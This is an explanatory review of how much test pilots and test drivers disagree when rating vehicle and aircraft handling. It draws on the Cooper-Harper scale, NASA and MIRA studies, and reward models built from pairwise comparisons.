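# Disagreement among expert raters about good vehicle and aircraft handling

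## What are experts judging when they rate handling?

Handling is how an aircraft or a car behaves while a person is trying to do something with it. Instruments can record that behaviour in detail, but engineers still rely on people to judge whether it is good. They ask test pilots, test drivers (trained drivers who rate cars for a manufacturer or a laboratory) and sometimes other engineers. These experts often disagree. This now also matters to researchers who train computer controllers on expert judgements, because a program that learns from several experts learns their differences as well as their skill.

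*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) uses a task called Chase, in which one fast jet pursues another that flies an erratic course for about twenty seconds. The pursuing pilot has to hold a set distance, keep the other jet in view and stay above a safe height. A pilot who responds to every turn at once has a rough ride, while one who flies smoothly lags a little. The three researchers think experts may well agree that the task involves a trade-off between quick response and smooth flight, but still differ over what those words mean and how much each quality should count.

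That is a supposition, since no pilots took part in their experiments. Pilots' time is expensive, so the experiments used a formula in place of an expert. It deducts points for every unit of distance from an ideal gap of 20, for losing the line of sight and for banking, and it deducts 100 points for each time step (about a second) below a height of 50. A second spent too low therefore loses as many points as a second spent 100 units out of position. The formula has no separate term for smoothness, so a pilot who cares most about a smooth ride would have written a different one. The same study's formula for a landing task does deduct points for g-force and changes in thrust. Bewley and colleagues spent several hours checking that their formulas led to sensible-looking flight, and they describe the formulas as a few among many equally reasonable ones.

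### Handling belongs to the pilot and the vehicle together

*The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Cooper and Harper, 1969) provides aeronautical engineering's standard definition of *handling qualities* as the properties of an aircraft that govern how easily and precisely a pilot can do the tasks its role requires. Because the definition includes the pilot and the task, it covers more than the airframe. Cockpit displays, the feel of the stick, turbulence and the pilot's stress all affect handling qualities, and Cooper and Harper saw no easy way to separate these factors.

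Fifteen years later, Harper and Cooper's *Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation* gave an example of how looking at the aircraft alone can mislead. An aircraft may respond crisply to a command to raise its nose, with no overshoot, yet swing up and down when a pilot tries to land it. An engineer who reads the test trace expects it to land well. The pilot, who corrects each movement as it happens and so forms a feedback loop with the aircraft, calls the handling poor. Both may be right, because the engineer is judging the aircraft alone and the pilot is judging the combined system of aircraft and pilot.

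The rating also depends on the task. In an otherwise good aircraft, a 150-millisecond delay in the pitch response is barely noticeable during hard manoeuvring, but it causes a substantial oscillation when the pilot tries to stop the nose on a chosen point and hold it there.

Assessing handling requires asking the pilot, because a record of how accurately the pilot performs does not show how much effort and attention the task took. Cooper and Harper explain that pilots adapt, so a pilot can fly a given task about equally well in aircraft with very different characteristics, but the bad ones demand more effort and attention.

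### The Cooper-Harper scale

Cooper and Harper's scale for rating handling runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Forty years later, Bailey, Jackson and colleagues (2009) still called it the international standard in *Cooper-Harper Experience Report for Spacecraft Handling Qualities Applications*. An evaluation pilot flies an aircraft or simulator in order to rate it. Before choosing a number, the pilot agrees on a task with the engineers, flies it, and answers up to three yes-or-no questions, normally taking his or her own skill as the standard.

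A pilot who answers "no" to the question "Is the aircraft controllable?" rates it 10 and answers no further questions. The question applies to the task as set, so the pilot may not answer "yes" because switching to an easier task would restore control. For example, Harper and Cooper give a fighter a 10 if it develops a growing oscillation in air combat, even if the oscillation stops as soon as the pilot breaks off the fight.

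*Is adequate performance attainable with a tolerable workload?* A "no" here leads to 7, 8 or 9.

*Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement?* A "no" leads to 4, 5 or 6, and a "yes" to 1, 2 or 3.

The answers sort aircraft into four categories. Only then does the pilot turn to the finer descriptions and choose a number.

| Rating | Category | The aircraft's faults | What the task demands of the pilot |
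|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satisfactory without improvement | None worth naming; excellent | Desired performance, compensation not a factor |
| 2 | Satisfactory without improvement | Negligible | Desired performance, compensation not a factor |
| 3 | Satisfactory without improvement | Some, mildly unpleasant | Desired performance with minimal compensation |
| 4 | Faults warrant improvement | Minor but annoying | Desired performance with moderate compensation |
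| 5 | Faults warrant improvement | Moderately objectionable | Adequate performance with considerable compensation |
| 6 | Faults warrant improvement | Very objectionable but tolerable | Adequate performance with extensive compensation |
| 7 | Faults require improvement | Major | Adequate performance out of reach, control not in doubt |
| 8 | Faults require improvement | Major | Considerable compensation just to keep control |
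| 9 | Faults require improvement | Major | Intense compensation just to keep control |
| 10 | Improvement mandatory | Major | Loss of control during some part of the task |

*Performance* in this table means how precisely the pilot and aircraft together do the task. The experimenters set two levels of it beforehand. For a landing, Harper and Cooper suggest two rectangles around the intended touchdown point, a small one for *desired* performance and a larger one for *adequate*. The standard covers more than where the wheels touch, so an aircraft that rocks from side to side on the way down has not given desired performance, even if it lands inside the small rectangle.

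*Workload* is all the mental and physical effort the task takes. *Compensation* is the part of that effort the pilot uses to make up for the aircraft's faults. Landing in a gusty crosswind is hard work in any aircraft, and compensation is the extra effort a poor aircraft requires.

Pilots can improve performance by working harder, which makes some cases hard to rate. A pilot may be able to hit the small rectangle only with extreme effort, and the scale has no line for that combination. Harper and Cooper would expect a 5, and they propose a check in which the pilot relaxes to the larger rectangle and notes how much effort is still needed. They object more strongly to ratings of 3.5, 6.5 and 9.5, which fall exactly between categories, because a pilot who gives one has avoided a decision that nobody else is better placed to make.

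Cooper and Harper warned engineers against treating the numerical ratings as measurements. They accepted that their scale was *ordinal*, meaning that a 4 is worse than a 3 and a 5 is worse than a 4, but nothing shows that the two steps are the same size. On an *interval* scale, such as temperature in degrees, equal steps represent equal amounts. Proving that pilot ratings work this way would require an independent measure of handling quality to compare them with, and Cooper and Harper knew of none. The step from 3 to 4, unlike the step from 4 to 5, also crosses a category boundary, from aircraft that need no change to aircraft that should be changed.

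Averaging pilots' ratings can produce a description that none of them gave. If one pilot gives a 2 and another an 8, the mean is 5, which on the scale describes an aircraft with adequate performance and considerable compensation. Bailey and colleagues quote Cooper's reply to a colleague who wanted an interval scale so that ratings could be averaged. Cooper was worried about indiscriminate averaging, and wanted analysts to read the pilots' comments and find out why their ratings differed.

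Cooper and Harper also meant the scale to be absolute, with pilots rating whether the aircraft is good enough for the task, regardless of what they flew just before. But some pilots avoid giving a 1 in case they later fly something better, although a 1 means only that the aircraft is excellent, and any number of aircraft can earn it.

### Car scales

Car makers use a looser scale. It has ten points and appears in *Subjective Rating Scale for Vehicle Ride and Handling* (2024), the current version of a document first issued in 1985 by the engineering society SAE International. Most car and tyre companies use the scale as a reference, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' draft standard *Automotive Vehicles-Vehicle Dynamics Test Methods* (2024).

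Higher numbers mean better handling in car ratings, the reverse of Cooper-Harper ratings. *Objective Evaluation of Subjective Driving Impressions* (Wolff, Hoppermans and Kraaijeveld, 2008) gives the international range as 1 for very bad to 10 for excellent. *Objective evaluation of a vehicle handling quality perception* (Konopiský, 2020) reports that the threshold of acceptability on an early version was 5. A rating of 3 therefore means that an aircraft needs no improvement but that a car's handling is unsatisfactory. Reversing the numbers would not make the two scales equivalent, because the car scale has no decision steps and no notion of compensation.

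Test drivers also use little of the rating scale. *Correlation of Subjective and Objective Handling of Vehicle Behaviour*, a thesis that reviews the car scales, gives the usable range as 6 to 9, because cars on the market seldom handle badly enough to come near the borderline. The thesis also describes an alternative by a researcher named Chen, which replaces absolute marks with seven points running from "worse" through "same" to "better", and adds a "don't know" option for drivers who would otherwise have to guess.

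The larger difference from aviation is that the task is less standardised. SAE International says a rating is valid only for the specified manoeuvres and for the state of the car, the road and the weather at the time. But the scale comes without instructions for carrying out an assessment, as the Bureau of Indian Standards points out, so two drivers who both give a 7 may have run different tests. At MIRA, a British proving ground, drivers chose their own manoeuvres and attended to whatever feedback they thought important.

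Several researchers have tried to adapt the Cooper-Harper scale for cars, without much success. Käppler, cited in the thesis, argues that the scale works in aviation because of its detailed wording, highly trained pilots, specific training in its use and closely defined manoeuvres, and that the car versions have lacked one or more of these.

### A vehicle, a driver or a recording

In all these cases, the expert has just flown or driven the vehicle. Experts also judge recordings and other people at the controls, which are different tasks.

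When a pilot rates a series of aircraft, the pilot stays the same while the aircraft change, and the pilot knows first-hand how hard each one was to fly. An instructor watching a student is judging the student instead. Cooper and Harper used "pilot-vehicle performance" for the precision that pilot and vehicle achieve together, and "pilot performance" for the manner or efficiency with which the pilot moves the controls. An observer in the next seat feels the car or aircraft move but doesn't know directly how much effort the person at the controls is making. Konopiský, who adapted the Cooper-Harper diagram to a driving simulator, drew up a separate version for passengers.

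A *trajectory* is the recorded course of one manoeuvre, including positions, speeds and control inputs over time. Someone who judges a trajectory hasn't felt the vehicle move, so they can't tell whether the steering felt pleasant. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a large current example from the driverless-car company Waymo. Expert labellers judge where a car ought to go by scoring possible five-second paths through rare and difficult traffic situations, from 0 for the worst driving to 10 for the best. Each situation comes with three paths, at least one of which has to score above 6.

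The fast-jet study's title can mislead aviation readers, because "handling behaviour" in this study means how well a person or program flies. The aircraft is the same in every recording and the flying varies, which is nearly the reverse of a Cooper-Harper experiment.

Most research on handling has asked people about vehicles they had just controlled, whereas programs that learn from human judgements normally use recordings. Findings about disagreement may not carry over from one to the other, because pilots adapt to the aircraft they fly. An aircraft rated 2 and one rated 4 both give desired performance, so their recorded flight paths may be much the same even though the pilot felt a difference. Recorded control inputs would show some of that difference. Cooper and Harper mention experiments in which the physical effort pilots put into the controls agreed well with their ratings, though they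 thought this held only where mental effort had not varied much.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A *reward model* is a function, learned from human judgements, that scores behaviour. A training program adjusts a controller by trial and error until the controller's behaviour scores well. Bewley and colleagues build their reward models from *pairwise comparisons*, in which an evaluator picks which of two trajectories is the better solution to the task. They cite experiments in which people found relative judgements easier than absolute ones and gave less variable answers. Pairwise comparisons also let several experts contribute without first agreeing on a common scale.

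Car engineers have used the same method. According to the thesis *Correlation of Subjective and Objective Handling of Vehicle Behaviour*, it detects small differences well but is slow. Comparing n cars takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 45 for ten cars. Researchers at MIRA shortened the work by having evaluators rank three cars at a time. Simple rankings also don't show how much better the preferred car was, and rankings from separate experiments don't share a scale.

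To get from choices to scores, researchers usually assume the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one option wins. Let G(A) be the total score of trajectory A, which is the sum of its rewards over all time steps, and G(B) the total for trajectory B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B)) / β))

where β is a positive number that sets how often the evaluator goes against the scores. Suppose the quick, rough pursuit scores 12, the smooth one scores 10, and β is 2. The difference divided by β is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Out of 100 answers, about 73 should favour the quick pursuit. With β at 0.5 the figure rises to 98, and with β at 20 it falls to 52 or 53, close to a coin toss. In their main experiments Bewley and colleagues set the error to zero, so that the artificial expert always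 chose the higher score, and they tried noisier ones separately.

The program learns the unknown scores from the known answers by searching for a reward function that makes those answers as probable as possible. The loss for each answer is the negative logarithm of its probability under the current scores. In the example, the loss is 0.31 for an answer favoring the quick pursuit and 1.31 for one favoring the smooth pursuit.

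Bewley and colleagues describe β as setting the probability of mistakes. With a single reward function behind all the answers, the 27 answers for the smooth pursuit have to count as mistakes. They may be mistakes, but they could also come from people who prefer smooth flying and would give the same answer every time.

### Why two verdicts can differ

*Random error* is variation in one rater's repeated judgments of the same thing. For example, a pilot might give an aircraft a 3 in the morning and a 4 in the afternoon, unaware that it is the same aircraft.

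*Preference diversity* means lasting differences between raters about which behaviour is better, even when they all understand the task in the same way. One test driver may like a car that turns sharply at the first touch of the wheel while another finds it nervous, and both would give the same verdicts next week. In its draft, the Bureau of Indian Standards says that the right sharpness of response depends on the driver's preference.

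*Underspecification* means that the task or question is stated so incompletely that raters fill the gaps differently. Two pilots told only to land may rate the same aircraft differently because one aimed for an exact spot and the other for a soft touchdown. Cooper and Harper attributed most large disagreements to incomplete planning of this general kind.

A *scale-use difference* is a rater's habit of scoring higher or lower than others while ranking the vehicles in the same order. One driver gives three cars 8, 7 and 6, and a stricter colleague gives them 7, 6 and 5. Pairwise comparison removes this problem, since the two drivers would choose the same car from every pair, but it doesn't remove the other three.

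The two experts who disagree about the pursuit may have been judging different tasks if nobody told them whether the jet behind was attacking the other jet or escorting it. If both knew it was trying to get into a firing position, they probably want different things from a pilot.

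## How far apart are pilots who rate the same aircraft?

On a ten-point scale, a typical pilot's ratings are a little over one point from the average of all the pilots who flew the same aircraft. For mediocre aircraft, the difference is closer to two points. *Fixed-Base Simulator Pilot Rating Surveys for Predicting Lateral-Directional Handling Qualities* (Taylor and Iliff, 1969), the main source of these numbers, describes an experiment at NASA's Flight Research Center in which 18 pilots and 6 engineers rated the same simulated aircraft in the same simulator.

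Disagreement was measured by the *standard deviation*, which is roughly how far a rating typically lies from the average. When ratings follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about two thirds lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two.

### Eighteen pilots in one simulator

The simulator did not move. It had a seat, a stick, a few dials and a colour display that gave an impression of the view outside. The pilots could control only roll, the tilting of the wings to left or right, because the rudder pedals did nothing. There was no turbulence. Taylor and Iliff varied how strongly and quickly the aircraft rolled, how fast its oscillations died away, and how far its nose swung sideways when the pilot moved the stick. They used nineteen combinations of these settings as the test aircraft and did not tell the pilots which one they were flying.

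Each pilot first practised on an aircraft that was easy to control and then on two that were very hard to control. Taylor and Iliff found that flying these extremes early helped to steady the later ratings. The researchers suggested manoeuvres such as rolling from a steep bank on one side to a steep bank on the other, turning through 90 degrees, and holding the wings exactly level. Pilots could change these, repeat them or add their own.

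Taylor and Iliff finished their report in December 1966, before the Cooper-Harper scale came out, and used an older scale. Ratings of 1 to 3 meant satisfactory, 4 to 6 acceptable but unsatisfactory, 7 to 9 unacceptable, and 10 unflyable. The older scale had the same category boundaries as the Cooper-Harper scale, but it was only a table of numbers and adjectives, with no yes-or-no questions to lead the pilot to a category.

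The median pilot's standard deviation from the pilots' average was about 1.3 points. Two pilots tied for the lowest, at 0.78, and the highest was 2.69. Four of the 18 pilots were below one point and three were above two.

A large standard deviation does not make a pilot wrong, since the average is only what the group thought. It combines consistent strictness with random scatter, and separating the two takes repeat ratings by the same pilot. The pilot whose standard deviation was 2.69 gave five further sets of ratings, described below, and was the furthest or second furthest pilot from the average in every one. Chance alone would rarely produce that, so this pilot probably had lasting habits or preferences that the others did not share.

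### Engineers did about as well as pilots

The six engineers' standard deviations from the pilots' average ran from 1.02 to 1.79, with a median of about 1.4. Taylor and Iliff saw no significant difference between the engineers and the pilots. The small gap between the groups arises largely because each pilot's own rating makes up one eighteenth of the average and pulls it slightly towards that pilot, while the engineers' ratings are not part of it. Comparing each pilot with the average of the other 17 would raise the pilots' median to about 1.4 as well.

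Some of the engineers could fly, so this does not show that people who can't fly rate aircraft as well as pilots do. The sample of six was also small, and the simulator had only roll control and no motion, which gave pilots little chance to use their experience.

Working alone, one engineer who was not a pilot also rated a much wider range of settings. Taylor and Iliff drew 45 charts from these ratings so that designers could look up the likely rating of a new aircraft. When they tested the charts on the aircraft the pilots had rated, the predictions had a standard deviation of 1.00 from the pilots' average. The predictions were closer to that average than the ratings of 14 of the 18 pilots, and closer than the engineer's own ratings of the same aircraft, which had a standard deviation of 1.37. Drawing smooth curves through many ratings had reduced some of the engineer's scatter. Smoothing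 cannot remove a consistent bias, but this engineer had very little.

### Pilots disagree most about mediocre aircraft

The standard deviation of the ratings was about 1.0 for the best aircraft and about 2.0 in the middle of the scale, and it shrank again towards the bad end. Taylor and Iliff give two reasons. First, the scale stops at 1 and 10, so a pilot who likes an excellent aircraft more than other pilots do can't give it a better number. Second, pilots are less certain about an aircraft with several faults. If it is slow to roll and tends to oscillate, for example, each pilot has to decide how much each fault matters.

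Taylor and Iliff proposed a simple model to show how the ends of the scale affect ratings. In the model, pilots' opinions follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2, wherever on the scale they centre, and any opinion beyond the end of the scale becomes a 1 or a 10. If opinions of an aircraft centre on 2, about 31% of them fall below 1 and become ratings of 1. The ratings then have a standard deviation of only about 1.5 and an average of about 2.4. The model matched the real ratings fairly well, but it predicted too many at the favourable end.

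If the model is roughly right, the same pilots will seem to agree more in a study of good aircraft than in a study of mediocre ones. A small spread among ratings of 1, 2 and 3 is therefore weak evidence that a study's procedure was good. Engineers also need pilots' ratings most for mediocre aircraft, because they can decide to fix a plainly unflyable one without asking several pilots.

### Naming a mission did not bring pilots together

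The ratings so far were for a "general" mission with no particular purpose, so some of the disagreement might have come from pilots imagining different uses for the aircraft. Nine of the pilots and three of the engineers therefore rated the same aircraft again for five named missions, each with a short description. The fighter needed a fairly rapid response, while the bomber needed stability more than speed. The supersonic transport carried passengers and had to be smooth. The re-entry glider was a research craft for the most highly qualified pilots, who would have to accept compromises. The light aeroplane was for a civilian with little experience.

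The table gives the nine pilots' standard deviations from the pilots' average for each mission.

| Mission | Median pilot | Closest pilot | Furthest pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1.32 | 0.78 | 2.69 |
| Fighter | 1.22 | 0.68 | 2.70 |
| Supersonic transport | 1.31 | 0.84 | 2.38 |
| Bomber | 1.51 | 0.94 | 2.31 |
| Light aeroplane | 1.55 | 0.86 | 3.03 |
| Re-entry glider | 1.71 | 1.12 | 2.89 |

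Taylor and Iliff concluded that naming a mission had not reduced the spread. The median was higher than before for three of the five missions, although with nine pilots the increase could be chance. The two missions with the highest medians were the ones in which pilots had to judge on behalf of somebody unusual, either a beginner or an elite research pilot. Someone rating the light aeroplane had to guess what a beginner could cope with, and experienced pilots may well differ in their guesses.

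Naming a mission did change the average rating, usually by about one point and rarely by more than two. The new averages were almost always the same as the general ones or worse, because each mission added requirements that some of the aircraft failed to meet. So the pilots did take the descriptions into account, but a description such as "smooth and sure" is much looser than a task with written limits, because each pilot has to decide how smooth is smooth enough.

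### What the spread means for two pilots

Suppose that two pilots rate the same aircraft, that neither influences the other, and that each one's deviation from the average follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.3. The difference between their ratings then has a standard deviation of

√(1.3² + 1.3²) ≈ 1.84

A two-point gap is 2/1.84, or about 1.09, of these standard deviations. If the differences are normally distributed, two pilots chosen at random would differ by two points or more on about 28% of aircraft.

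The calculation treats ratings as continuous, as if a pilot could give a 3.4. With whole numbers, opinions of 3.4 and 5.1 become ratings of 3 and 5, and the chance that two pilots differ by at least two points rises to about 41%. The chance also depends on where the aircraft falls on the scale. With continuous ratings, it is about 16% for good aircraft, where the standard deviation is 1.0, and about 48% for aircraft in the middle of the scale, where it is 2.0.

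The 1.3 includes each pilot's consistent strictness or leniency, so the result applies to pairs drawn at random and may be wrong for a particular pair. Two strict pilots from the same test squadron would agree more often than the calculation predicts. A strict pilot and a lenient one would differ more often, with the strict pilot usually giving the worse rating.

A gap between two ratings matters more when it crosses a category boundary. Pilots who rate an aircraft 4 and 6 both want improvements, but pilots who rate it 3 and 4 disagree about whether it needs any.

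An aircraft whose average rating among all pilots is exactly 3 is just inside the satisfactory category. With a standard deviation of 1.3, about 35% of pilots would still call for improvements, assuming that any opinion above 3.5 becomes a rating of 4 or worse. Two pilots would disagree on whether the aircraft needs improvement about 46% of the time (2 × 0.35 × 0.65), so a second pilot's verdict would match the first's only slightly more often than a coin toss would. If the average were 2, only about 12% of pilots would call for improvements, and two pilots would disagree about 22% of the time.

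### Test pilots in a failing airliner

The NASA pilots flew simple aircraft, used an old scale and chose many of their own manoeuvres. Professional test pilots using the Cooper-Harper scale might agree better. *Handling Qualities Rating Scale* (Turazza, Macedo and Bidinotto, 2024) describes an experiment at the University of São Paulo in which test pilots flew a simulated Boeing 777 through a series of emergencies: a failed engine, an elevator (the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose) that had lost 75% of its effect, an engine stuck at half power, and ice on the wings. The paper gives the number of pilots as six in its description of the method and its chart captions, but as seven in a later passage and in a table of the pilots' experience.

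On one task, the pilots' ratings ranged from 2 (negligible faults) to 9 (intense effort needed to keep control). Turazza and colleagues had expected little variation, since every pilot flew the same aircraft through the same task. They ask whether the scale is reliable enough for certifying aircraft, and suggest that data science and artificial intelligence might provide a less subjective tool.

The range from 2 to 9 is less surprising given the NASA results. If six pilots' ratings scatter around the middle of the scale with a standard deviation of 2, the gap between the highest and lowest will average about five points and reach seven on about one task in eight. Turazza and colleagues chose this range as a striking example from the 26 tasks they discuss. Their pilots may have disagreed only about as much as Taylor and Iliff's did over mediocre aircraft.

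In another of their cases, the one with the weakened elevator, ratings for one task ran from 2 to 7. Yet in the recorded flight data, no pilot crossed any of the five limits used to detect a loss of control. One limit bounds the normal combinations of bank and pitch angle, for instance, and another does the same for airspeed and structural load. The researchers classed a manoeuvre as a loss of control if it crossed three or more limits.

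This shows that the pilot who gave a 7 was in no danger of losing control, but it doesn't show that the rating was wrong. A pilot who gives a 7 finds fault with performance and workload but doesn't doubt that the aircraft can be controlled, so the rating can fit a flight that stays inside all five limits. Macedo, Bidinotto and Bromfield used the same simulator and emergencies in *Loss of Control in Flight*, and they point out that none of the limits measures how hard the pilot is working. When they grouped the ratings and the limit crossings into normal, borderline and lost control, the two agreed only weakly to moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.47 (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order).

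The pilots disagreed most about control on an instrument approach with ice on the wings. The simulator read the position of the stick only once a second, to imitate slow reactions by the crew. Every pilot called the task difficult and mentally demanding, but their ratings ran from 5 to 10, and three judged that they had lost control. Macedo and colleagues report that the pilots tried different remedies: some used the rudder pedals to make up for the late roll response, some set the two engines to different power, and some made small, rapid movements of the stick. The rating partly reflects the pilot's technique, so a pilot who found a good one could honestly rate the aircraft as better.

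Differences in flying technique don't explain every disagreement. On an approach with the weakened elevator, only one pilot reported high physical and mental workload, and said the aircraft was under control but did not follow the inputs. Turazza and colleagues found nothing distinctive in how this pilot flew, so they attributed the assessment to how the workload felt. They also report cases where pilots flew the same way but placed the aircraft in different categories.

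Macedo and colleagues are more positive about their ratings. They analysed 108 ratings from six pilots at 18 test points. To reduce the spread, they gave the pilots written limits for every task and had an engineer ask them the scale's questions in order. Only about 6% of the ratings were outliers, which they take as a sign that the method was coherent, but pilots can disagree widely without producing many outliers. They displayed the ratings in box plots, which normally mark a value as an outlier only if it is far from the middle half of the data, relative to the width of that half. If six pilots give 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the middle half is so wide that no rating on the scale could be an outlier.

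Turazza and colleagues think the simulator also made the ratings milder. Its platform could not tilt beyond 15 degrees and its controls gave no force feedback, so pilots felt less of the aircraft's bad behaviour than they would have in flight.

### Agreement on workload and on effectiveness

A Cooper-Harper rating combines performance with workload, and pilots might agree more on one than on the other. Adelman and Donnell (1988), in *An empirical study comparing pilots' interrater reliability ratings for workload and effectiveness*, examined a method in which pilots separately rated workload and technical effectiveness, which is roughly how well the aircraft's equipment does its job. Pilots agreed considerably more on workload. The result held across different aircraft, pilots, tasks and forms of the rating scale, so it was probably not specific to one experiment.

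The result is surprising because effort is private, which would seem to make it harder to agree about than results. It also seems at odds with the case of the only pilot who found the 777 approach exhausting, although one pilot on one task proves little. Effectiveness may be the vaguer idea. Pilots have just felt the workload they are rating, but to rate effectiveness they have to compare the equipment with their own idea of what the mission needs, and those ideas may differ.

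Interrater reliability usually compares the differences between raters with the differences between the things they rate, so it doesn't show how many points apart the raters are. If some tasks were easy and others exhausting, but the equipment worked about equally well in all of them, workload ratings would be more reliable than effectiveness ratings even if pilots were equally far apart on both. Adelman and Donnell's result is therefore a reason to ask about workload and effectiveness separately, but it gives no figure to compare with the 1.3.

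### Electric aircraft

Much recent work on handling concerns electric aircraft that take off and land vertically and cruise on wings. This work usually relies on small panels of pilots. *Vertical Motion Simulator Handling Qualities Testing of a Piloted eVTOL Vehicle* (2025) estimates the effects of a low battery and overheated motors from the comments and ratings of four helicopter test pilots. If four pilots' ratings have the typical NASA standard deviation of 1.3, the highest and lowest will differ by about 2.7 points on average.

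It is also not obvious who counts as an expert on an aircraft that is neither an aeroplane nor a helicopter. In *Taming the Tilt*, Milz, May and colleagues (2026) tested a system that puts all the controls on a single stick. People without flying expertise got used to it quickly, while conventionally trained pilots needed more time. This is an early impression from a few simulator sessions, and Milz and colleagues say firmer conclusions would need a larger study.

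The largest of these recent panels had ten members, five test pilots and five operational pilots. In *Characterizing the Pilot Experience during Motion-Simulated eVTOL Approaches* (Monk, Feary and colleagues, 2025), each pilot flew at least 45 approaches in a simulated electric aircraft, trying to land within ten feet of a target. The winds varied, and there were three levels of automation. At the lowest level the pilot slowed the aircraft by hand, while at the highest the aircraft slowed itself and held its course to the hover point, leaving the pilot to manage height.

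The average Cooper-Harper rating improved from 5.40 with the least automation to 4.67 with the middle level and 3.46 with the most. Monk and colleagues don't report how far apart the pilots were on any one condition. Over 311 landings the average rating was 4.53 with a standard error of 0.10, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. But that figure reflects differences in wind, descent angle and automation as well as differences between pilots, so it can't be compared directly with Taylor and Iliff's.

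The pilots agreed much more when they compared the three systems. All ten liked the most automated one best, and nine ranked the manual one last. The systems differed greatly, so comparing them was easier than rating one mediocre aircraft. Still, pilots whose individual ratings ranged from satisfactory to intolerable were almost unanimous about which system was better.

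## How far apart are test drivers who rate the same car?

Trained test drivers can give the same car ratings that differ by half the scale, and they often disagree about whether a change has made it better or worse. In the most detailed experiment, eight drivers at the MIRA proving ground rated sixteen versions of one saloon (Chen, 1997, *Subjective And Objective Vehicle Handling Behaviour*).

### Sixteen versions of one saloon

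Chen varied eight features of a prototype front-wheel-drive car: the front and rear tyres, the front and rear dampers, the resistance to roll at each end, the position of bags of lead shot, which affected how quickly the car started turning, and how much the front wheels steered themselves over bumps. Each feature had two settings, which allows 256 combinations. Chen used sixteen, and each setting appeared in eight of them.

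The drivers had 5 to 25 years of experience. One trained MIRA's new test drivers, and six had worked for years in the same vehicle dynamics department. Before each test of the altered car, the driver drove a reference car of the same make and model. Drivers did not know the altered car's set-up. They chose their own circuits and manoeuvres but avoided hard cornering, and a session typically lasted 45 to 90 minutes. They then answered 49 questions on a scale from 1 (worse than the reference car) through 4 (the same) to 7 (better).

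Chen had tried the method beforehand with four drivers and a Lexus. On most questions their ratings were within three points of one another, which Chen considered relatively good agreement. But three points is half the length of the scale, the difference between a 3 (slightly worse than the reference) and a 6 (much better).

The main results were less encouraging. For the first set-up, Chen calculated the average rating on each question and a 95% confidence interval, the range that probably contains the average a large group of similar drivers would give. On most questions the interval included 4, so the eight drivers' ratings did not show whether the car was better or worse than the reference. An interval around 4 could also mean that everyone found the two cars alike, but Chen examined the individual ratings too and found little agreement.

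*Correlation of Subjective and Objective Handling of Vehicle Behaviour*, the later thesis that reviews the car scales, tests the same ratings more directly. For each question, it calculates the squared correlation between two drivers' ratings of the sixteen set-ups, for all 28 pairs of drivers. The squared correlation is 0 when the two drivers' ratings are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly in step. It is also 1 when the drivers rank the set-ups in exactly opposite orders, so even a high value would not always have meant agreement. The thesis reports surprisingly little similarity between any two drivers.

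Neither thesis dropped a driver for inconsistency. The later one checked whether each driver answered related questions alike, such as two questions about body roll, and found few matches that made no sense. But it advises caution with driver F, who answered the questions about a sudden jerk of the steering wheel for only four of the sixteen set-ups and never answered four other questions.

In other car studies, the spread was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than among the pilots, whose typical standard deviation was about 1.3 on a ten-point scale. According to the thesis *Correlation of Subjective and Objective Handling of Vehicle Behaviour*, Walter Bergman of Ford found that a standard deviation of two points was common for cars, even among highly trained drivers. Some of those drivers must have gone outside the usual range of 6 to 9, since marks within that range can hardly have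 a standard deviation above 1.5. The researcher Sano, who used a simulator, generally found a standard deviation of less than one point. The thesis attributes this smaller spread to the simulator, which gives every driver the same conditions.

### Constant differences and crossed rankings

A gap between two drivers' scores need not mean that they want different cars. Here are some invented ratings on Chen's scale:

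| Set-up | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| X | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Y | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Z | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Drivers 2 and 3 each differ from Driver 1 by one point on every set-up, so by the size of the gap they disagree with Driver 1 equally. But Driver 2 is only stricter, which is a difference in how the two drivers use the scale. Subtracting each driver's average from their ratings makes the ratings of Drivers 1 and 2 identical.

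Driver 3 prefers W to X and Y to Z, and Driver 1 has the opposite preference in both cases. They disagree on two of the six possible pairs, and subtracting each driver's average rating doesn't remove the disagreement, because both average 4.5. Drivers 1 and 2 would advise an engineer to choose Z over Y, while Driver 3 would recommend Y.

A constant difference between drivers can still matter when the engineer wants to know whether a car is better than the reference. Driver 1 says car Y is better, while Driver 2 says it is about the same.

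Chen looked for constant differences between drivers in the Leeds data and found none. No driver always rated higher than the rest, and no driver's ratings were simply a stretched version of another's. The low correlations in the later thesis also indicate that the drivers ranked the cars in different orders, because adding a constant to one driver's ratings, or stretching them, leaves the correlation unchanged.

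Real ratings can combine the two effects. In 1973 Bergman published average ratings from evaluators he ranked high and from others he ranked low. Chen reproduces them, and these are the figures for how four cars responded to sudden steering:

| Evaluators | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Car 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranking | 6.94 | 7.79 | 6.60 | 8.47 |
| Low-ranking | 6.12 | 7.13 | 6.62 | 6.80 |

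The low-ranking evaluators were about 0.8 points stricter on average. They also preferred car 2 to car 4 and car 3 to car 1, while the high-ranking evaluators preferred the reverse.

Bergman started with twenty evaluators and kept nine, because a trial suggested that their ratings would represent a consensus. In the sudden steering test, the correlation between ratings and a single measurement of the car's sideways slip was 0.99 for the high-ranking evaluators and 0.36 for the low-ranking ones. Chen objects that the 0.99 correlation applies only to drivers whom Bergman picked for thinking alike.

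Chen also suggests that the low-ranking evaluators were judging the car by more than one property, and shows that two measurements together fit their ratings almost exactly. This is weak evidence, because the equation has three adjustable numbers and there were only four cars. The objection to the selection is still sound, because dropping the drivers who disagree always raises agreement, whether or not they were wrong.

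### One driver's repeat test

Rankings can also cross because of random error. To check this, Chen had driver G, a project engineer with five years' experience, rate one set-up a second time after two months. The two sets of ratings differed by 0.79 points on average, and by more than one point on only four questions, three of them about how the car turned into a corner.

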